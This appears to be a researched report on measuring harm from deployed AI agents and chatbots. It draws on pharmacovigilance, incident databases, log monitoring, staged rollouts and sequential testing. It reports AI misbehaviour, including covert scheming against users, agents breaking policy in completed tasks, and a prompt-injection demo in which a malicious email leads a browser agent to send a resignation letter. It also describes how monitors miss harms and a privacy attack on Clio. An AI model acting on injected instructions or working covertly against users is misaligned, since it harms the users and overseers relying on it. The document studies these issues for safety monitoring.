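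For harms like these, the reporting fraction is close to zero, so the formula gives almost no reports however many people use the product. Averaging their reporting fraction with that of visible harms would be misleading. If users report 12% of unwanted purchases but never notice stolen data, and the two are equally common, the overall fraction is 6%, yet even a billion sessions would produce no reports of the theft.

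Harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion, rarely produce a single event that someone could report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026). The paper covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children. All the accounts came from third parties such as journalists, regulators and people bringing lawsuits, and none came from a child.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for signs of AI systems covertly working against their users' wishes. It notes that professional developers may be unable to publish transcripts because their work is confidential, while less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can tell how much higher without AI companies' internal monitoring data.

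### What AI incident databases count

The two best-known AI incident databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Volunteers submit mostly news stories to the AIID, while the OECD monitor uses AI to sort news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also listed 5,312 hazards that had not yet caused harm.

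These totals depend heavily on how each database works. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later may count as a new incident. In the AIID, 123 named contributors supplied 84% of all submissions. If a few of the most active stopped contributing, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in AI.

An incident must pass six filters to be included in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record of it and report it, and then the database's maintainers must find the report and judge it relevant. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, only 1 in 64 would be included. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user has a good chance of being included. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a case that may never reach a journalist,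 in which a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, has the same weakness. One independent research site supplied its largest block of records, and companies that disclose more problems appear more often. It also records a malware campaign only once, however many victims there were. It therefore warns against using the counts to estimate how common incidents are or to judge which company's products are riskier.

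Statisticians can sometimes estimate what two lists have both missed, using a method called capture-recapture. If one list has *n*₁ incidents, the other has *n*₂ and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

Suppose one database lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The estimated total is 200. Together the databases list 140 different incidents, so about 60 are missing from both.

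The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers violate this assumption. If only half of all incidents reach the news, the estimate of 200 covers only that half, and the true total is 400. In an extreme case from aviation, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) abandoned a planned capture-recapture estimate because its data already included the two lists it meant to use for comparison.

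No capture-recapture estimate for AI incident databases appears to exist. A useful one would need a source that does not depend on the news, such as insurance claims or hospital records.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. A rising count could reflect a change in any of them.

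Comparing two years can remove some of the uncertainty, because the reporting fraction cancels out if it stays constant. In that case, if reported incidents double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. But if the reporting fraction has halved, harm per use has risen by a third. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI increases reporting, while individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for attention using data on Google searches. The correction could remove part of a real increase, since people also search more when harm becomes more common.

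Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on chatbots and self-harm. They asked in how many conversations each year a US user sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encouraged or failed to discourage either. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six concerned individual people, while three described safety tests and three were general accounts.

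Two of those general accounts raised the estimated number of harmful conversations in the database from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Much of the increase therefore came from the addition of general accounts, and is not evidence that chatbots had become thousands of times more harmful. After the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts from the OECD monitor's data, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

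They then made a separate estimate from company figures. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to estimated US use of all the main chatbots, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also used OpenAI's published test results for several models to estimate that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

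| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds while the rate per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the databases would have seen the total rise but not that the rate had improved.

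The gap between a handful of cases and millions of conversations does not measure under-reporting. The individual database cases mostly involve deaths, injuries or lawsuits, while the company-based estimate counts poor answers, many of which may have led to no injury.

The estimate of millions may also be too high. OpenAI's test results came from conversations it described as "challenging", and its models may do better in ordinary ones. The researchers also assumed that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT, and that those chatbots respond equally well. This is doubtful for the character-based chatbots popular with teenagers, which are designed to be engaging and tend to agree with the user. When the researchers allowed for rough errors in their estimates, their model gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell, a 10% probability that both were growing, and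 a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive.

As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot, so the researchers could not check whether Gemini's rate matched OpenAI's.

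## What can an AI company see in its own usage records?

If a patient collects a prescription in March and goes to hospital in April, the health insurer records both events because it has to pay for them, whether or not anyone suspects that the drug caused harm. Medical regulators can search these records for harms that nobody reported. An AI company can search its usage logs for unreported harms too, and in some ways the logs are better suited to this than insurance records.

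### Sentinel and the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The 2007 US law that allowed the FDA to order studies after approval also required the agency to build a system for active surveillance, which became the Sentinel System. In April 2024 it covered about 129 million people with current health insurance, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025).

Insurers and health systems, including Aetna and Humana, hold the data. As the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains, each one converts its records to a shared format, removes or masks details that directly identify patients, and controls who can see the records. The Sentinel Initiative describes four steps for answering a question:

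1. The FDA sends a study design to Sentinel's operations centre.
2. The centre sends the same computer program to each organisation with suitable data.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records and returns results that do not identify patients.
4. The centre combines the results for the FDA.

Unlike a database of voluntary reports, Sentinel lets the FDA count the people who took a medicine and compare them with similar people who did not. In 2019, data from a small pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil and armodafinil, which treat sleep disorders such as narcolepsy, might cause heart defects in babies. Two FDA analyses in Sentinel found no link. After a medical journal described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to study how often this happened in children. It also weighed other evidence, then approved new warnings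 for the whole class of drugs.

The FDA also screens Sentinel for unsuspected harms. For the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide, the software flagged nausea, a known side effect, but also obesity and sleep apnoea, which many people have before they start the drug. By September 2025, only two screening analyses had led the FDA to open an investigation, and it had closed both investigations at the first stage.

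Insurance records leave out a lot of medical information. From 2022 to 2024, the FDA judged Sentinel's main system inadequate for studying 134 safety concerns. For concerns unrelated to pregnancy, the most common reason was missing clinical detail, such as laboratory results.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up in 1990, is smaller but faster. Eleven health organisations supply electronic medical records, and researchers check every week whether chosen conditions are more common after a vaccine than in a comparison group, according to the CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. In 2020, *Meningococcal Vaccination* put the system's coverage at about 10 million people a year, or 3% of the US population. In 2008, this method revealed that a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine was causing extra fever seizures in toddlers, according to Healthcare Innovation's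 *Vaccine Safety Datalink Relies on EHR Data From Integrated Health Systems*.

Weekly checks need a stricter threshold than a single study does. If researchers ran 52 independent tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Real weekly tests reuse earlier data, which lowers that chance, but it would still be far above 5%.

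*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 review of this method, found no use of it for medicines other than vaccines. It suggests this is because exposure to a vaccine is brief, the harms under study tend to follow soon afterwards, and many people receive a new vaccine within a short time. Browsing agents share these features, since a wrong payment takes an instant and a popular product can have millions of sessions within days. A company could therefore compare rates of sudden harms every day. The method would be much less useful for slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

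Voluntary reports are still necessary even when medical records are available. In 1999, 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants led the CDC to recommend postponing use of RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. Because of the reports, researchers knew what to look for. CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an October 2026 opinion piece from a University of Minnesota research centre, points out that studies then confirmed the risk by comparing vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones.

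### How AI logs compare

An AI company can count its own sessions by product version and tool, and see each step the agent took, without having to persuade a dozen insurers to cooperate. It can also look up the session behind a complaint, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends.

Logs can also reveal problems in tasks that appear to have gone well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a test in which web agents had to follow a written policy while managing software projects and online shops. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

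An AI company's logs usually end when the session does. The company can see its agent book a flight, but not the airline turning the traveller away because the agent misspelled the name. A health insurer, by contrast, can see what happens to a patient later, whichever doctor the patient goes to.

| | Voluntary reports | Medical records | AI usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number exposed | Unknown | Known | Known |
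| Detail of each use | What the reporter remembers | Product and date | Every step, if the company keeps it |
| Later harm | Only if someone reports it | If the patient seeks care | Rarely |

Whoever controls the records can also influence what the public learns from them. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) lists "political safe harbor" among the requirements for a successful system. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* reported in May 2026 that the FDA had blocked publication of studies that drew on millions of patient records and supported the safety of COVID-19 and shingles vaccines. An AI company has commercial reasons to hold back bad results, and often nobody else has the data.

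### How Anthropic monitors computer use

When Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, it monitored the feature with a method called hierarchical summarisation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method.

AI companies usually rely on classifiers, which are programs that score each interaction for signs of a known harm. A classifier can easily miss a click farm, an operation that clicks on adverts so that advertisers pay for customers who don't exist. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may just be testing a website. If the same person asks 5,000 times, the classifier may score every request as harmless, because the fraud shows only in the pattern across requests.

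Anthropic's method has four steps:

1. An AI model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text). The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world outcome.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on how that person uses the product. It cites typical interactions as evidence.
3. The model assigns the report a level of harm, following written definitions and examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag clearly harmful use that the definitions omit.
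4. Staff read the reports that look worrying. If they agree with a report, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

The open-ended instruction in the third step proved useful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the definitions had not covered.

To validate the first step, staff compared summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from Anthropic's testers. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. For a user with 500 interactions, about ten summaries would be incomplete, which would hardly affect a report on a click farm. But detecting that an agent deleted one important folder may depend on a single summary.

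These percentages also don't measure how much harm the whole system catches. Sumers and colleagues compared the final harm ratings with human judgements but published no figures. The reviewers started from the same summaries, so they could have missed anything the summaries left out.

Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the system found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Claude regularly refused requests that broke Anthropic's rules. These findings are reassuring about misuse but are little evidence about accidents, because the system looks for people who use Claude to cause harm, and a user whose files Claude deletes by mistake has done nothing wrong. To find such cases, the company would have to ask the model whether the agent did something the user had not requested. This seems feasible, because the summaries already record what the user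 wanted and what happened.

### Patterns across many users

Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how one model records the topic of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and another model writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts browse the groups without reading the conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

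Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81. At that price, a company could analyse a million conversations a day for about $490. Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected problems when it launches new capabilities. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. This makes it a poor tool for finding rare harms. If the minimum were 50 conversations and a harm occurred in one of every 100,000, a million conversations would contain about ten cases, and Clio would discard them even if it had grouped them perfectly.

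*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares two groups of agents and highlights actions that are more common in one of them, much as drug analysts compare shares of reports. A company could use it to compare an agent before and after an update, without having to name the misbehaviour in advance. In three test settings, reviewers using the tool found a confirmed problem within the first four actions they looked at, with 6 to 23 times less effort than random sampling. The reduction in effort could be smaller in a live product, where harmful actions may be much rarer.

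### Finding weaknesses is different from counting harm

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it searches for weaknesses in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker tries a prompt injection on a simulated run of the browser's agent, analyzes the response and tries again. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

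When the attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for improvements elsewhere, such as in its monitoring or the agent's safety instructions. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent retrained this way. It can also copy attacks it sees outsiders use and put them through the same process.

OpenAI's automated search for attacks on its browser can prevent harm, but it can't measure how much harm occurs. If the search found twice as many attacks next month, the browser might have become weaker or the automated attacker might have improved. OpenAI's account doesn't include the rate of successful attacks on users.

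Companies have published some rates from live use, such as OpenAI's figure for calculator hacking. The largest set of figures on agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Of these calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

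Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Anthropic does not report how many of them were mistakes, so the figure measures only exposure to possible harm.

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that, with experience, users shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may work for code, which a programmer can often restore, but a user who interrupts an agent after it has sent a payment is too late. A company that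 worries that users of its browsing agent will approve actions without reading them could track the same figures from launch.

### What the logs miss

Some usage records are never kept, and others may be deleted before anyone notices harm. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, excluded customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days and a user finds a strange payment on a bank statement six weeks later, nobody can check what the agent did.

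Another gap is business and API use, all of which the published Clio results left out. Anthropic's later study included API use, but its researchers could not reliably link separate requests into one session, inspect the underlying data or tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. A harm that takes ten steps could therefore look like ten unrelated actions. The customer that built the agent may be able to see the whole session, but it can't compare its agent with those of Anthropic's other customers.

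Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have even less information because they receive no logs from copies running on other people's computers. Only whoever runs a copy can monitor it.

Harm outside the session is even harder to track. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring of health AI should ideally extend to what happens to people's health afterwards. The paper, written mostly by Google employees, warns that separate organisations hold the necessary data and may be unable to combine it.

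Finally, a company may not know how much its classifiers miss. Suppose a product has a million sessions a day and a harm occurs in ten of them. A classifier that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions would flag eight real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Even after confirming the eight, reviewers would not know whether the classifier had missed two cases or 200.

Staff could look for missed cases in a random sample of unflagged sessions. But by the rule of three, they could check 300,000 sessions, find nothing and still be missing about ten cases a day. It takes less work to create sessions that contain a known harm and count how many the classifier catches, though this measures its performance only on harms that staff have thought of.

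### The privacy objection

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and relationships, and a browsing agent may see a user's entire inbox. Critics can reasonably object that keeping all this for safety monitoring creates a new danger, because stolen logs could harm many people at once and people tend to find new uses for stored records. *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reported that US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wanted to examine millions of people's records for links between vaccines and autism. He planned to work with state organisations that help health systems share patients' records. Davis lists avoiding "mission creep", the gradual addition of new purposes, among the things that made the Datalink successful.

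Anthropic's main reply is that software can find patterns without people reading private conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues audited Clio's output from 5,000 conversations, they found no groups that revealed private information. The summaries of computer use contain more detail about individual users, so Anthropic restricts access to them as it does to the original conversations.

Clio's protections may be weaker than that audit suggests. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used artificial medical conversations to attack their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations.

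Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, it presented a pilot in which outside researchers could use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. It also commissioned an independent privacy audit, in which the auditors failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers among the outside researchers or their acquaintances. Both results can be true because the auditors assumed a less capable attacker.

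Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues found these difficult to apply to detailed written summaries. The guarantees are easier to apply to counts, such as the number of unrequested payments, and a company often needs only a count to track a known harm. But the methods that provide them usually add random error, which could obscure a rise from five cases to ten.

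A regulator could also limit the risk by following Sentinel's model and sending the same question to several AI companies, which would run it on their own logs and return only totals. The companies would first need to agree on a common format, as Sentinel's insurers did. This would avoid a central store of private conversations, but it would not protect users from the company that already holds their data.

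A company could also keep less data. It might record that an agent sent an email, when it was sent and whether the user approved it, but delete the email's text and the pages the agent had read. Staff could still count emails sent without approval, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an instruction hidden in one of those pages had caused the agent to send one.

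## What can a staged rollout detect?

Usage records help a company count harms once people are using a feature. The company can also limit how many people use the feature while it counts. In a staged rollout, it releases the feature to successively larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or withdraw.

Before approval, a drug company typically gives a new medicine to a few dozen people in phase 1 trials, hundreds in phase 2 and up to several thousand in phase 3, and regulators can halt the trials. After approval, the staging mostly stops. A popular drug can go from a few thousand trial participants to a million patients without anyone having to approve the steps in between.

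### Medicines with restricted distribution

Regulators control who can get some risky medicines even after approving them. Until June 2025, the US programme for clozapine did this by making dispensing conditional on blood tests.

Before ending the programme, the FDA examined studies covering 20 years of data. According to the FDA (2025), the drug still endangered patients' white blood cells. The risk was greatest in the first 18 weeks of treatment and never fell to zero. But doctors understood it better than when the US approved the drug in 1989, and outside advisers concluded that doctors should keep testing patients' blood but should not have to document the tests through the programme.

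Isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, remains restricted under a safety programme called iPLEDGE. In December 2021 its manufacturers moved the programme to a new computer system, and many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in. The failure disrupted treatment for many patients, and the manufacturers were still fixing it a month later, according to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. In February 2026 the agency approved looser rules that let doctors allow home pregnancy tests during and after treatment, but not before it. The FDA's *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November* (2026) moved the start date from 8 August to 15 November, partly to allow more testing of the computer system.

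In November 2026 the FDA also ordered changes to the programmes for thalidomide and two related cancer drugs. The changes allow home pregnancy tests in some cases and drop certain patient surveys, according to OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026).

These programmes control access, but they do not admit more patients in planned steps as evidence comes in, so they are not staged rollouts. Such a restriction can easily outlast its usefulness unless someone decides in advance what evidence would justify lifting it.

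### When a stage is also a test

Software companies can release a feature in smaller steps, because they can turn it on or off for each account. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system at Uber. In the paper's example, 1% of users get a new feature on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over the next four days. Until the last day, an equally large random group keeps the old version for comparison. Software monitors both groups and alerts the developers if the new version does worse. The developers or the system can then withdraw it.

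Uber's example tracks logins, orders and crashes. An AI agent could delete a user's inbox without affecting any of these. A small release limits the damage from any fault, but it tests for a particular harm only if the company has decided several things beforehand:

- which harm it is looking for, such as a payment the user did not request
- how it will measure the harm, such as confirmed cases per 100,000 sessions
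- how much exposure it needs, such as 300,000 sessions
- how long it will wait afterwards, such as six weeks, so that users can spot the payment on a bank statement
- what result would stop the rollout, such as one confirmed theft

An average can hide an increase in the worst outcomes. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) compare the whole distribution of video start delays at Netflix, because a new version could leave the average delay unchanged while giving more viewers a very long wait. Similarly, the average user rating of an AI agent might rise after an update that makes small mistakes rarer but disastrous ones more common.

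The simplest schedule moves to the next stage after a fixed number of days, but a day with few sessions provides little evidence. Zhao and colleagues also describe a schedule that waits for enough data to detect a problem of a chosen size, and another that adjusts the speed of the rollout to the estimated risk. For a rare harm, a company should set a minimum number of sessions as well as a minimum wait.

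### How large should each stage be?

If no harm occurs in a stage, and the company would have seen any that did, the rule of three gives the upper bounds in the second column below. The third column shows the much weaker bounds that apply if the company relies on user reports, receives none, and users report 6% of harms, the median for medicines.

| Users in the stage | Upper bound if the company sees every harm | Upper bound if users report 6% of harms |
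|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 20 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 16,667 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 1 in 20,000 |

The increase in users from one stage to the next matters as much as the size of each stage. If a stage of *n* users passes without harm, the rate of harm could still be 3/*n*. A next stage with *k* times as many users could therefore have 3*k* harms, whatever *n* is. Even if the company detects every harm, going from 1,000 users to 50,000 could produce 150 harms, compared with 15 for a fivefold increase.

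These figures assume that later users resemble the earlier ones, but pilot users often differ from the people who get the feature later. For its browser pilot, Anthropic looked for trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. This was a sensible way to protect people, but it made the pilot less likely to reveal harms that depend on sensitive accounts. Choosing users at random helps only if the company draws them from everyone who will get the feature. Zhao and colleagues warn that an experiment in a couple of cities may miss problems that appear elsewhere.

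A short stage also misses harms that take time to appear. A two-week trial of clozapine would have covered only a small part of the 18 weeks in which the blood disorder it can cause is most likely. Anthropic also found with Claude Code that people supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience.

Attackers may wait until a product is popular. Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page that gets 100,000 visitors. If one visitor in a million uses a particular AI agent, the page will probably reach none of the agent's users. If one in 100 does, it will reach about 1,000. During a pilot, an attacker has little reason to write an attack on the agent, and one who already has a good attack may save it for later. The rate of harm per user can therefore rise because the product has grown, and a pilot without incidents can't rule this out, however long it runs.

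### Checking the results more than once

A company will want to check for harm during a stage so that it can stop early if something is wrong. But each extra check raises the risk of a false alarm, as with the weekly vaccine checks. If a company ran five independent tests of a harmless feature at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%.

The overlap between looks at accumulating data lowers that figure. Suppose the data arrive in five equal batches, and *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the standardised results of each batch. The test statistic at look *k* is

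*Z*ₖ = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₖ)/√*k*

and the correlation between an earlier look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*). It is 0.71 between the first two looks and 0.89 between the last two. At the 5% level, a test raises an alarm when its statistic falls outside −1.96 to 1.96. The chance that all five stay inside that range is about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of a false alarm.

| Looks at accumulating data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
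|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, gives a figure closer to 19% for five looks, but that is the result for ten looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives nearly 20% for ten.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, using a 1.58% significance level at each of five looks at the data keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. McPherson also argued that researchers should fix the number and timing of their looks in advance.

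Safety monitoring can involve many more looks. The FDA often uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain one way to run it:

1. Before monitoring begins, analysts decide when they will look and estimate how many cases to expect by each look if the product adds no risk.
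2. They simulate the monitoring of a harmless product many times and record the strongest apparent evidence of harm in each simulation.
3. They set the alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of the simulations ever cross it.
4. At each real look, they calculate the evidence and raise an alarm if it crosses the threshold.

If *O* cases have occurred and analysts expected *E*, the evidence is the log-likelihood ratio

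LLR = *O* ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*)

when *O* is greater than *E*, and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a company plans to monitor continuously until it would expect ten cases. The threshold is then about 3.5. At the point where it expects two cases, six cases would give an LLR of 2.6 and seven would give 3.8, so the alarm sounds at seven. A single test at the 5% level would have sounded it at six. In this example, the price of being able to check at any time is one more harmed user.

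Stricter thresholds do not correct a bad comparison. Schuemie and colleagues checked 2009–10 swine flu vaccines for links to conditions that they did not believe the vaccines could cause, such as a bruised toe. When they compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, 28.0% of these conditions raised a false alarm. Using MaxSPRT reduced the rate to 18.3%, and adding a correction for bias reduced it to 5.4%. When they instead compared each person's risk soon after vaccination with that person's risk at other times, the rate was only 4.3% with no correction.

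The Vaccine Safety Datalink team ran into a similar problem during its early work on weekly monitoring. A newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the older one, contrary to the trials. Davis attributes this result mainly to better data collection, which had changed the recorded seizure rate over time.

An AI company can avoid much of this bias by comparing users with a random group who don't yet have the feature. It could also track something that browsing should not affect, such as complaints about a subscription price. If those complaints rise too, the company should suspect that its comparison is still biased. It should also account for the fact that one user's sessions tend to be similar, because Zhao and colleagues found that treating sessions as independent raised too many false alarms.

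Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, used the records of more than 43 million people to simulate month-by-month safety monitoring of the country's vaccination campaign. MaxSPRT, a statistical test for repeated checks as data accumulate, would have flagged anaphylaxis on 30 April 2021 and myocarditis on 30 September 2021, before the Korean authorities acted on either. It raised no alarm for heart attacks or for a bowel condition unrelated to vaccination. But the researchers chose these conditions partly because they knew what had happened, and EMA had already linked the vaccines to myocarditis in July 2021.

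The insurance records in the Korean study also arrived late, so the researchers had to adjust for cases not yet in the data. An AI company would have the same problem with payments that users notice weeks later. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that sequential methods generally assume data from earlier tests will not change.

These tests suit harms that also happen without the product or that are common enough to count. They are unnecessary for a harm so serious that one confirmed case should stop the rollout.

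### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic expanded its browser agent, now called Claude in Chrome, in steps over about a year. In August 2025 it offered a pilot to 1,000 subscribers to Max, then its most expensive plan for individuals. Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites and certain other risky sites. By default, Claude asked users before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data.

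Anthropic ran its attack tests in an "autonomous mode" with fewer of these approvals. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% across the 123 test cases. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to people, they cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that users could make good decisions about the risks.

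In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber. The company had a new test, in which an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each environment. In August 2026 it made the extension available on all paid plans (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). By then, no attack in the pilot's test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and used stronger attacks from professional testers.

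| Release | Who could use it | Main attack test | Success with the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; 0.3% for Fable 5 |

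The percentages in the table do not form a single falling trend, because the tests changed. In the November 2025 test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with that month's safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. In the harder 2026 test, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, they succeeded 16.7% of the time. Some settings and the grading also changed, but the difference suggests that a low rate may partly reflect weak attacks. The newest models did much better on the harder test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards and 0% with them.

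General availability brought more users and also reduced human approval. By default, Claude now approves actions it considers safe, after a classifier has checked them against the user's request. If harm per session rises, Anthropic will need to work out whether the cause is the new users, the reduced human approval or new attacks. Releasing the two changes separately would have made the cause easier to identify.

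Even a perfect attack test would not give the rate of harm among users. For prompt injection, that rate is roughly

harm per session = chance of meeting an attack × chance that it succeeds × chance that success causes harm

If one session in a million is attacked and 11.2% of attacks succeed, there are about 1.1 successful attacks per 10 million sessions. If the product becomes popular and one session in 10,000 is attacked, a success rate of 0.3% results in 3 per 10 million, so each session is more dangerous even though the defences are far better. The formula also leaves out accidents that involve no attacker, such as booking the wrong flight.

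Neither Anthropic's announcements of the three releases nor its safety guide gives a rate of harm among users. The guide describes the risk only as "not zero". The company does collect some evidence from live use, and it adds attacks found through real-world monitoring to its training library. Outside researchers who test AI browsers can't supply this rate because they don't have the session records.

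Anthropic also published no numerical criteria for expanding access. Before the pilot, it said it wanted to consider a wider range of attacks and get the success rates "much closer to zero". In November it said its improvements had informed the decision to expand, and in August 2026 it said its defences gave it confidence. The test results improved before each step, which is consistent with a careful rollout, but nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped the expansion. A published threshold would also have needed a rule for harder tests, because otherwise the company could meet the threshold by keeping an easy test.

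### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

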